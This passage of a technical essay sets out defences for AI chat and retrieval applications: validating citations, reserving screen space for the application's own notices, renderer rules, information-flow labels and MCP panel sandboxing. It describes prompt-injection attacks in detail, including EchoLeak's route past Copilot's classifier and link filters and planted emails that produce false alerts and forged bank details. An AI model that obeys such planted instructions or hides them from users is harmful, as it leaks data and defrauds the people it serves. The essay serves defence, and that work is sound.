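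OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends markers to developers who do their own retrieval. The model writes a source identifier such as "turn0file1", optionally with line numbers, and the application turns it into a link. OpenAI supplies a program for extracting the markers, but it checks only that an identifier consists of permitted characters, so "turn0file99" would pass even if the search had returned three files. OpenAI tells developers to validate citations before displaying them, so anyone who copies the program has to add a comparison with the search results.

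When OpenAI or Google runs the web search itself, the developer receives finished references. These also contain positions, but the positions mark a passage in the answer rather than in the source. Sample code from Google prints that passage under the label "Cited text". In the example, the passage is the model's own sentence about Spain winning Euro 2024, with a link to Al Jazeera. A developer who put that sentence in quotation marks beside the link would attribute the model's words to Al Jazeera.

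Google's *GroundingMetadata* describes another format, with one list of retrieved sources and a second list that connects parts of the answer to them by number. In older models, each connection could have a confidence score between 0 and 1, but Gemini 2.5 and later models don't include these scores.

| Interface | What identifies the source | Text from the source | What the position refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
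| Anthropic Citations | Document number and title | The cited passage | The source |
| OpenAI web search | Address and title | None in the citation | The answer |
| OpenAI file search | File identifier and name | None in the citation | The answer |
| Google Search annotations | Address and title | None in the citation | The answer |
| Google grounding metadata, company documents | Address and title | The retrieved text | The answer |

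OpenAI's *File search* explains that the file search interface leaves out the retrieved passages by default. Developers can still build quotations from these passages, but they have to request them.

### A procedure for checking references

An application that does its own retrieval can build the source list in seven steps:

1. After the search, give each retrieved document a new random code.
2. Record the code, the document's text, its metadata and the time of retrieval where the model can't change them.
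3. When the model has answered, reject every pointer whose code is not in the record.
4. Reject every pointer whose position lies outside the document.
5. Copy the quotation from the recorded text.
6. Take the title, author and link from the recorded metadata.
7. List the retrieved documents that the answer did not cite under a separate heading.

The codes have to be random because otherwise an attacker could name one in planted text. In the bank-details attack on Copilot, the attacker could write an email telling Copilot to cite item one because every source list has an item one. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion codes, so an attacker writing an email before the search can't predict the right one. A fake search result inside a file fails too, because the application never issued its code. However, the attacker can still tell the model to cite "the lease", and the model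 can look up the code.

OpenAI advises developers to give a source the same identifier every time, and warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors. An application can follow most of this advice by keeping a permanent identifier in its own records and giving the model a temporary one in a familiar form, such as "turn0file" followed by a random number. The model may miscopy a long number, but the result will almost certainly not match any identifier the application issued, so the application will reject it.

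Step 4 is easy to get wrong, because some programming languages don't report an error when a position is past the end of the text. If a pointer gave characters 20 to 60 of Anthropic's 36-character sample, Python would return the text from 20 to the end, and the reader would see what looks like a normal quotation.

Recorded metadata is only as reliable as the person who wrote it, so the application should show which account uploaded a file. For an email, it should show the sender's full address and whether the sender is outside the company. For a web page, the domain name is harder to fake than the headline, and Google's example uses the domain name as the title.

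### Four documents and one answer

Suppose the search for the notice period returns four short documents. The codes here have two characters to keep them readable.

| Code | Recorded source | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q7 | Lease, clause 14, legal department | The tenant may end the lease with six months' notice. | Notice must go by registered post. |
| m2 | Memo on repairs, a colleague | The warehouse roof leaked in March. | The landlord paid for the work. |
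| t9 | Guide to leases, a law firm's website | Notice periods vary widely. | Check your own contract. |
| b4 | Email, outside address | The notice period is now thirty days. | Please confirm by Friday. |

The model writes an answer of three sentences, each with a pointer.

| Sentence in the answer | Pointer | Result | Quotation on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm must give six months' notice. | q7, sentence 1 | Accepted | "The tenant may end the lease with six months' notice." |
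| A later amendment confirms this. | z5, sentence 1 | Rejected, because the application never issued z5 | None |
| The landlord will pay for the move. | m2, sentence 2 | Accepted | "The landlord paid for the work." |

If the application rejects z5 but removes only the reference, the false sentence about the amendment stays on the screen, and the browser studies suggest that few readers will notice the missing reference. It is safer to remove the sentence too, or to ask the model for a new answer and check that one.

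The third sentence passes every check although the quotation is about a roof. The quotation appears to support it because a reader can't tell which work the landlord paid for without seeing the sentence before the quotation. An application can reduce this risk by also displaying the neighbouring sentences.

The guide and the email go into the separate list, where the reader can see that an outsider gave a different notice period. The difference might be a sign of fraud or a real change that the lease doesn't yet reflect.

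If instructions planted in the email worked, the model might write "thirty days" and cite the lease. The application would then display the lease's "six months' notice" directly below the false answer. The victim of the bank-details attack would have had to open the file to see such a contradiction. This advantage depends on showing the quotation from the start, because few readers would click or hover to see it.

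### What each step secures

| Step | Assertion it helps to secure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | Retrieval | The model obeys an order to cite a document by name |
| Record of the search | Existence and retrieval | The page changes or disappears later |
| Rejecting unknown codes | Existence and retrieval | A false sentence stays without its reference |
| Checking positions | Existence of the passage | The passage is irrelevant |
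| Copying the quotation | Existence of the exact words, and makes support easier to judge | The quotation misleads out of context |
| Recorded metadata | Makes authority easier to judge | An attacker supplied the metadata |
| Separate list of uncited documents | None, but it exposes omissions | The list is too long to read |

None of the steps secures derivation or protects against a planted page.

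The separate list can easily become too long. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT received an average of 43 addresses per question, while its answers cited about four. But across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, retrieved pages that the answers didn't cite supported 14–53% of the claims. The models may not have taken the claims from those pages, but a reader who saw only the cited ones would have missed evidence. An application could combine duplicates and put documents that give a different number or date at the top.

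### Checking support

Somebody or something has to understand both a sentence about a roof and a claim about moving costs to notice that the first doesn't support the second. The sources cited in AI answers often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, downloaded the cited pages and used another model to judge them. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of claims the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

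The cited pages supported fewer of the models' claims when the models were allowed more tool calls (searches and similar actions). When the limit rose from two calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine many of them.

Their method may exaggerate the problem. If a citation came at the end of a passage, their software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that it may not have been meant to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research queries they describe, because every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 queries per model.

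Other tests have produced higher scores. Rao and colleagues mention one benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. In another, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Because these results vary so much, developers can't assume a published rate applies to their own application.

An application could have a second model compare each sentence with its quotation before displaying the answer. The second model also makes mistakes, especially when a passage is on topic but makes a different point. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models accepted 40–63% of such legal citations. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested eight models on nine types of error in scientific citations and found that the models' mistakes were concentrated in the types that require understanding the meaning.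 Letting the models reason before answering helped most with these types.

Paying for a larger model to check citations may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 624 claim-source pairs and found no statistically significant difference between them on factual support. But a panel of six models produced the reference labels, so a mistake that most models share could have counted as correct.

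These error rates matter if the application displays a "checked" label. Suppose 300 of 1,000 citations don't support their sentences, close to the rate Seo and colleagues found. A checker that accepts half of those and 95% of the 700 good ones would approve 150 bad citations and 665 good ones. About 18% of the citations labelled "checked" would then be unsupported, compared with 30% without the checker. Legal citations are hard to judge, so a checker would probably accept fewer than half of the bad citations in easier material. Even so, it would be better to use the checker to remove or flag citations than to award a badge.

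The checker is also a language model that reads text from outsiders, so an attacker can try to plant a passage that instructs it to approve everything. The application can limit this by giving the checker only the sentence and the cited passage with its neighbours, and by accepting only "supported", "not supported" or "unclear" as output. Then, if the model cites the real lease for "thirty days", the checker won't receive the attacker's email. The sentence could still contain instructions, because planted text may have determined its wording.

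An attacker who controls the cited page doesn't need to inject a prompt into the checker, because even an uncompromised checker will approve a false claim that the page contains.

When the stakes are high, a person can do the checking instead of a model, because planted instructions can't take control of a person the way they can a model. But people can overlook a difference or trust a quotation that misleads without its context. For account numbers, dates and amounts, a plain text search for the same figure is more reliable than a person or a model.

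### Correct citations that the answer did not rely on

Wallat and colleagues distinguished correct citations from faithful ones because a document can support a statement even when the answer came from somewhere else. They proposed two signs of a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant fact in the document, the answer should change too, or the model should rely on something else. Adding an irrelevant document should not change the citation.

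Their experiment with planted words, which Khan and Bhuyan later repeated, tested the second sign. The ranges in the table cover Khan and Bhuyan's four sets of questions.

| Document that received the words | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated document | 12% | 2.1–10.8% |
| Retrieved document that the answer had not cited | 57% | 2.9–14.8% |
| Document that the answer had cited for another statement | 55% | 10.6–19.7% |

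The percentages show how often the model then cited the altered document for the statement. Part of the gap comes from how the teams counted. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the new answer repeated the old statement, which happened 63–70% of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. That could raise the 2024 rates by about half, but it can't explain the whole difference between 57% and 15%.

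Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cited the altered passage may have been following their prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages. After the change, the altered passage did contain the words of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not examine individual cases to find out how often this happened.

A reader would have the same difficulty. In the Heath Ledger example, someone who opened the summary of the Batman episode would find the four added words and conclude that the citation was fine. A pointer citation would quote those words exactly.

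Changing how models cite has had limited success so far. Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding correct answers doesn't help, but they could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points, and they didn't let the agents run their own searches. They suggest penalizing the model during training whenever a citation follows planted words. Van Dort and Heuss strengthened the parts of a small model that seemed to control citation. On questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

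An application can test from outside the model whether an answer was derived from a document, using the first sign that Wallat and colleagues proposed. It changes "six months" to "nine months" in a temporary copy of the lease and asks the question again. If the answer changes to nine, it depended on the lease. If it stays at six, the model probably took the number from its training or from another document. In the bank-details attack, changing the number in the victim's file would have left the attacker's number in the answer, so the application could have withheld the answer.

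The test takes at least one more model run per citation, and several if the answers vary between runs. That is too slow for a casual question but reasonable before a large payment. The test works best for facts that software can change cleanly, such as numbers and dates.

### Citations added after the answer

Some systems let the model answer first and then search for pages that support the answer. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the model had not seen the pages when it answered. Ding and colleagues added the relevant citations in their experiment this way. Onweller and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which Saxena and colleagues compared this method with citing during writing and found a trade-off between how many statements get a citation and how many citations are correct.

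Searching for a finished answer also favours pages that agree with it. If a model has repeated an attacker's claim that the notice period is thirty days, searching for that sentence will favour pages that mention thirty days, and the attacker may have published one. Searching again with the original question makes contradicting pages more likely to appear. In either case, the application should label the results "related pages" instead of "sources", since the answer can't have come from them.

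In *Attribute first, then generate* (2024), Slobodkin and colleagues have the system select passages before it writes, which brings the citations closer to how the answer was produced. An application could then give the model only those passages for the writing step. If it selected the lease but not the email, the email's instructions would not be in the context when the model wrote the notice period. The attacker would have to influence the selection instead, and the application could show the user the selected passages.

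## Keeping the application's own messages apart from generated text

Generated text can be made to look like a message from the application, as with the false account alerts in Gemini and ChatGPT summaries. Checking quotations against their sources doesn't expose these alerts, because they cite nothing the user could open. To recognize one as false, the user has to know which parts of the screen only the application can write to.

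### The line of death

Web browsers have always had this problem because they display strangers' pages inside their own window. Eric Lawrence, who has worked on both of Microsoft's browsers, explains the usual solution in *The Line of Death* (2017), a post on his blog text/plain. An attacker who controls a block of pixels can make it look like anything, including a part of the browser. The browser therefore reserves the top of the window for itself, and a page can draw only below that area. Lawrence calls the border the line of death because a user who trusts something below it may be trusting an attacker.

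Some of the attacker's text still appears above the line. A site's owner chooses the title and icon on the browser tab and registers the domain name in the address bar. The owner also controls the rest of the address, so a site unrelated to PayPal can include PayPal's name there.

Many chat applications have a similar gap because they let a model write a short title for each conversation and show it in the sidebar, outside the answer. If a planted document influences that title, an outsider has put a few words in the application's own part of the screen. The application should limit the length of these titles and never style them like notices.

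### A reserved area for notices

A chat application can keep its own messages apart from generated text by reserving a strip above the conversation for account alerts and badges. The code that detects a new login sends a fixed sentence straight to the strip, so the alert never passes through the model. The renderer confines each answer to its own box, and nothing inside the box can overlap the strip. If the fixed sentence has a blank for something like the device's name, the application has to restrict what can fill it. Otherwise, an attacker could put a phone number in the alert by signing in from a device with that number in its name.

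The strip works best if it is always visible. Chrome on phones hides the address bar when the user scrolls down, and *The inception bar* (Fisher, 2019) showed that a page can then draw a fake one. Fisher himself used his own fake by accident. He suggests that Chrome always keep a little of the reserved space on the screen, which would leave slightly less room for the page.

The Windows 8 version of Internet Explorer gave up nearly all of that space. Lawrence asked for a permanent mark in the corner but didn't get it. A security tester at Microsoft built a copy of PayPal's site that intercepted even the gestures for bringing up the browser's controls and showed fake ones instead.

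### Why a copy in the answer still works

Outlook's web version displayed the notice "This message is from a trusted sender" in the same area as the sender's text, and phishers began adding the same notice to their own emails. A "verified" badge inside an answer has the same flaw, because a model can also generate the word and a check mark.

Putting the application's own notices in a separate strip helps only users who know that genuine notices appear nowhere else. According to Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, the project's research found that users have a poor understanding of the "line of death", the boundary between the browser's own interface and the web page. Familiarity and visual cues, such as logos and account names, matter more than position.

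Security specialists can miss a copy too. In 2007, visitors from a large financial company showed Lawrence a printed picture of a browser window with a fake window inside it. They had passed it around their information security department and nobody could tell it was fake, even though the inner window used the Windows XP style and the outer one used the Windows Vista style.

Lawrence's favourite remedy was a personal name or picture for each site, which an attacker wouldn't know. A chat application would have to keep this name or picture out of the model's context, or planted instructions could make the model print it. The remedy would probably protect few people, since most of the bank customers in the 2007 experiment entered their passwords even when their chosen picture was missing.

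Chromium advises developers to prefer warnings to reassuring signs, partly because attackers have less reason to imitate a warning. That reason is weaker in chat, where the false alerts in Gemini and ChatGPT were both warnings. Chromium acknowledges that some scam sites display false security warnings to sell technical support. But developers can still apply the advice by labeling text that comes from a stranger, since an attacker gains nothing by copying that label.

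Developers can also make fake notices less useful. The Chromium project points out that a fake permission prompt does limited harm because clicking it doesn't grant the permission. Similarly, the button in a genuine chat notice could open the account settings inside the application, and the notice could leave out phone numbers and outside links. An imitation would then have to send the user somewhere else, and the renderer could block the link or show where it leads.

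Covering part of a genuine prompt is more dangerous than copying the whole prompt. If an attacker covers the name of the site requesting camera access with another name, the user's click grants a real permission to the wrong site. Chromium keeps sites' explanations out of permission prompts because attackers could use them to mislead the user. Approval requests worded by an AI agent have the same weakness, since planted text can influence how the agent describes the action.

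### Rules for the renderer

The renderer can enforce four rules on every answer, whether or not an injection has worked.

| Rule | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only basic Markdown, such as paragraphs, lists and tables | Imitation buttons, banners and windows | A false alert in plain words |
| Load no outside images automatically | QR codes, tracking images and data hidden in image addresses | Images that the user chooses to load |
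| Show the full destination beside each link | Link text that names a different site | Redirects and lookalike domains |
| Put an origin label on every copied passage | A stranger's exact words posing as the assistant's | A paraphrase of those words |

text/plain's *Security Surfaces* (2025) explains that users can't base a security decision on the link destination that a browser shows in its bottom corner. It appears below the line of death, where the page can draw a false one, and the page's code can change the destination at the moment of the click. A chat renderer that accepts only Markdown avoids both problems because the answer contains no code.

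The displayed address may still belong to a service that redirects the user elsewhere. The application could follow the redirect in advance and show the final address, but if planted instructions have put confidential data in the link, that request would send the data to the attacker. The application can more safely label the link as a redirect without opening it.

An application can prevent most leaks through links by making a link clickable only if its exact address appears in the question or a retrieved document. An attacker can plant an address but doesn't know the confidential data that the model would later add to it, so the resulting address won't match the planted one. A small leak remains possible if the attacker plants several complete addresses and has the model choose one, as in the 2024 attack on Copilot that leaked a yes or no about Microsoft's earnings.

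### The link filter that EchoLeak evaded

Microsoft 365 Copilot already had rules for links and images when researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. The attacker sent an email that looked like ordinary business text addressed to an employee, so Microsoft's classifier didn't recognize the instructions in it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, the model put confidential data from its context into a web address controlled by the attacker.

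Copilot's filter should have removed that address. But Markdown lets a link's address appear either directly after the link text or elsewhere in the answer. Willison explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Copilot displayed links of the first kind only if they led to approved targets, but Microsoft had forgotten to apply this rule to the second kind.

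The image filter had the same gap, which was worse because a browser loads images without a click. The browser would also load images only from approved domains, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams domain, hosted a service that fetched any address it received, so the attacker could use it as a relay. *EchoLeak* reports that the email also told Copilot not to mention the email, and that the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

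Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and said it had no evidence of real attacks. Its later changes reportedly include removing embedded images and any links in the second notation from outside content.

A filter is more reliable if it runs after the renderer has interpreted the Markdown, because links then have the same form whichever notation the model used. The list of approved image sources should contain specific addresses instead of whole domains, and should exclude any service that fetches other pages on request.

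### Fixed rules and classifiers at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft divides its defences into deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic ones, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. It prefers deterministic defences but considers reliable detection of planted instructions an unsolved research problem. Google's published measures, including the protections for Gemini in Chrome, can be divided the same way.

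| Company | Fixed rules | Defences that can miss an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Blocks known ways of leaking data through images and certain links; limits which files Copilot can use; leaves sending a drafted email to the user | Cautious system prompts, Spotlighting, Prompt Shields |
| Google | Restricts which sites Gemini may use for a task; asks before a purchase or sign-in | Training against planted instructions; a second model that checks each action |

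Spotlighting changes outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The application can put random delimiters around the text, insert a special character between words, or encode the text in a form the model can decode. The system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. The application marks the text every time, but the model may still obey it, so Microsoft classes the method as probabilistic. Microsoft trained Prompt Shields, the filter that missed the bank-details email, on known injection techniques and keeps updating it.

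EchoLeak defeated both kinds of defence. The classifier misclassified one email because of its wording, and it may misclassify another even after an update. The link filter worked as written but covered only one notation, and a developer could close that gap completely.

The fixed rules in the table protect data and restrict actions, but none stops a model from writing a false warning with a phone number in it. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend, and notes that text is added to a model's context precisely to influence the answer. To stop a false warning in plain words, both companies therefore depend mostly on the defences that can miss an attack.

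### Origin labels for mixed answers

An application can label a copied passage exactly because it can record which document the passage came from. The label is less exact when the model writes a new sentence from several documents. If the assistant answers that the lease requires six months' notice but that thirty days may be enough, the words "may be enough" could have come from the outside email, the law firm's guide or the model's training. As Willison notes, the model can't take a text's source into account. The application could prompt the model to name the source of each phrase, but the label would then be generated text too.

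Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, tracks where data came from without relying on the model. The application attaches a list of origins to each piece of data, and anything it computes from several pieces inherits all their origins. In the lease example, the application labels the answer with the origins of all four retrieved documents, including the two from outside the company, even if the model used only the lease.

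Such a label includes every retrieved document that influenced the answer, but it often also includes documents that had no effect. Suppose one in five documents in a company's search results comes from outside the company, independently of the others. An answer based on five documents would then carry an "outside content" label 67% of the time, and one based on ten documents 89% of the time. Answers from a web search would always carry it, and users would soon ignore a label they saw so often.

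The method is more useful for deciding what the application may do with the data. A developer could specify that text from an outside source can never enter the notice strip, switch on a badge or fill in a payment's account number. The application enforces this in ordinary code, so the rule holds even if planted instructions control everything the model writes. Microsoft's FIDES research project uses information-flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection in agents.

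Under such a rule, the forged bank details would have been marked as coming from the attacker's email, and a payment tool would have rejected them. It would also have rejected a genuine account number from a supplier's invoice, because the invoice comes from outside too. The company would need a separate, trusted record of its suppliers' accounts.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If Bob copies Eve's false sales figures into a memo by hand, the application will record Bob as their origin. And because a label doesn't show whether data is true, a colleague's honest mistake will pass as internal data.

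The application can label answers more precisely by using a separate model call for each document. One call reads only the lease and returns the notice period, and another does the same with the email. The application then displays "six months" beside the lease and "thirty days" beside the email. Instructions in the email can change the email's row but not the lease's, because the call for the lease didn't include the email. Separate calls take more computation and suit questions with short answers. A summary that weighs the documents against each other needs a call that reads all of them, and the application would have to label the summary with all of their origins.

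The application stores these information-flow labels outside the prompt, where planted text can't change them. *EchoLeak* recommends putting tags around outside content in the prompt, but Ye and colleagues showed that a model may ignore such tags.

### Other companies' panels in a chat

Some applications now let outside services display whole interfaces, such as forms, maps and dashboards, in a conversation through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to such services. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026) announced these interfaces as an official extension in January and listed Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and the assistant Goose as supporting them.

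The service supplies a small web page, which the host application displays in a sandboxed frame. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, the frame prevents the supplied page from reading the host's cookies, changing the surrounding page or taking the user to another page.

ChatGPT and Claude put one frame inside another, for reasons that Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes*, works through using ChatGPT:

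- If ChatGPT inserted the panel's code directly into a single ordinary frame, the browser would treat it as part of ChatGPT's site. Its scripts could then read ChatGPT's stored data if they were able to run.
- A stricter frame with no site identity would be safe, but the panel couldn't store anything of its own.
- Loading each panel from its developer's server would force ChatGPT to approve a new domain for every app.

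The outer frame therefore loads a small standard program from a separate domain that the host controls, with a different subdomain for each app. This program puts the panel's code into the inner frame. The panel can store its own data but can't read data belonging to ChatGPT or another app.

The specification *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) requires sandboxed frames and requires the host to block connections to any domain that the service has not declared. However, a dishonest service can declare its own domain, and it may not need to, because a panel can send what the user types to the service through the host. The sandbox protects the host's data, but not a password that someone enters in a panel resembling a login form. Salomon and colleagues list phishing as a threat and warn that a panel can still display misleading content.

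Users therefore need to see where a panel begins and who supplied it. The specification says that hosts "should clearly indicate sandboxed UI boundaries", but it also lets a service request a panel without a visible border. Anthropic's *Design guidelines* say that panels in Claude have a border on phones but not on the web, unless the developer chooses otherwise. OpenAI's *UI guidelines* say that ChatGPT always adds the app's logo and name before the panel, so users see a label that the panel's code doesn't draw.

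Anthropic also restricts which apps can show their own icon in Claude's title bar. The app's service must either have a verified listing or be a custom connection whose address matches no listed service, and the names shown must not include "Claude" or "Anthropic". Otherwise, Claude shows the listing's logo or the connection's usual icon.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want panels to look native. Anthropic tells developers to use Claude's colours for backgrounds, text and borders, and OpenAI tells them to use system fonts even in full screen. This makes the product look consistent, but it also removes differences that could help a user notice an outside developer's panel. A preview version of the Model Context Protocol's *Design Guidelines* allows panels to follow the host's style but bars them from containing chat bubbles, system notifications, permission dialogs or anything that looks like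 the host's text box.

An attacker can ignore such design rules, so the companies have to enforce them. Anthropic reviews software for its directories when developers submit it and again later, and OpenAI's *App guidelines* warn that plugins that break the rules can be removed from the directory. The host can also inspect a panel's code before displaying it, but the panel's content arrives separately. An honest email app that has passed review might therefore display a stranger's false alert in its panel, under the app's name.

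*MCP Apps* explains that a panel can "quietly update the model's context for later", so the panel's text may also influence an answer that appears outside its frame, without the app's name or border. OpenAI's *App security whitepaper* says that panels in ChatGPT pass only narrowly limited information back to the model. A host that tracks where data comes from could keep the app's label on that information and on every answer the model writes with it in the context.

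The host could also put a border around every panel and label it with the service's name, even if the developer asked for neither. The standard allows this, since Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* lets the host make the final decisions about its own interface.
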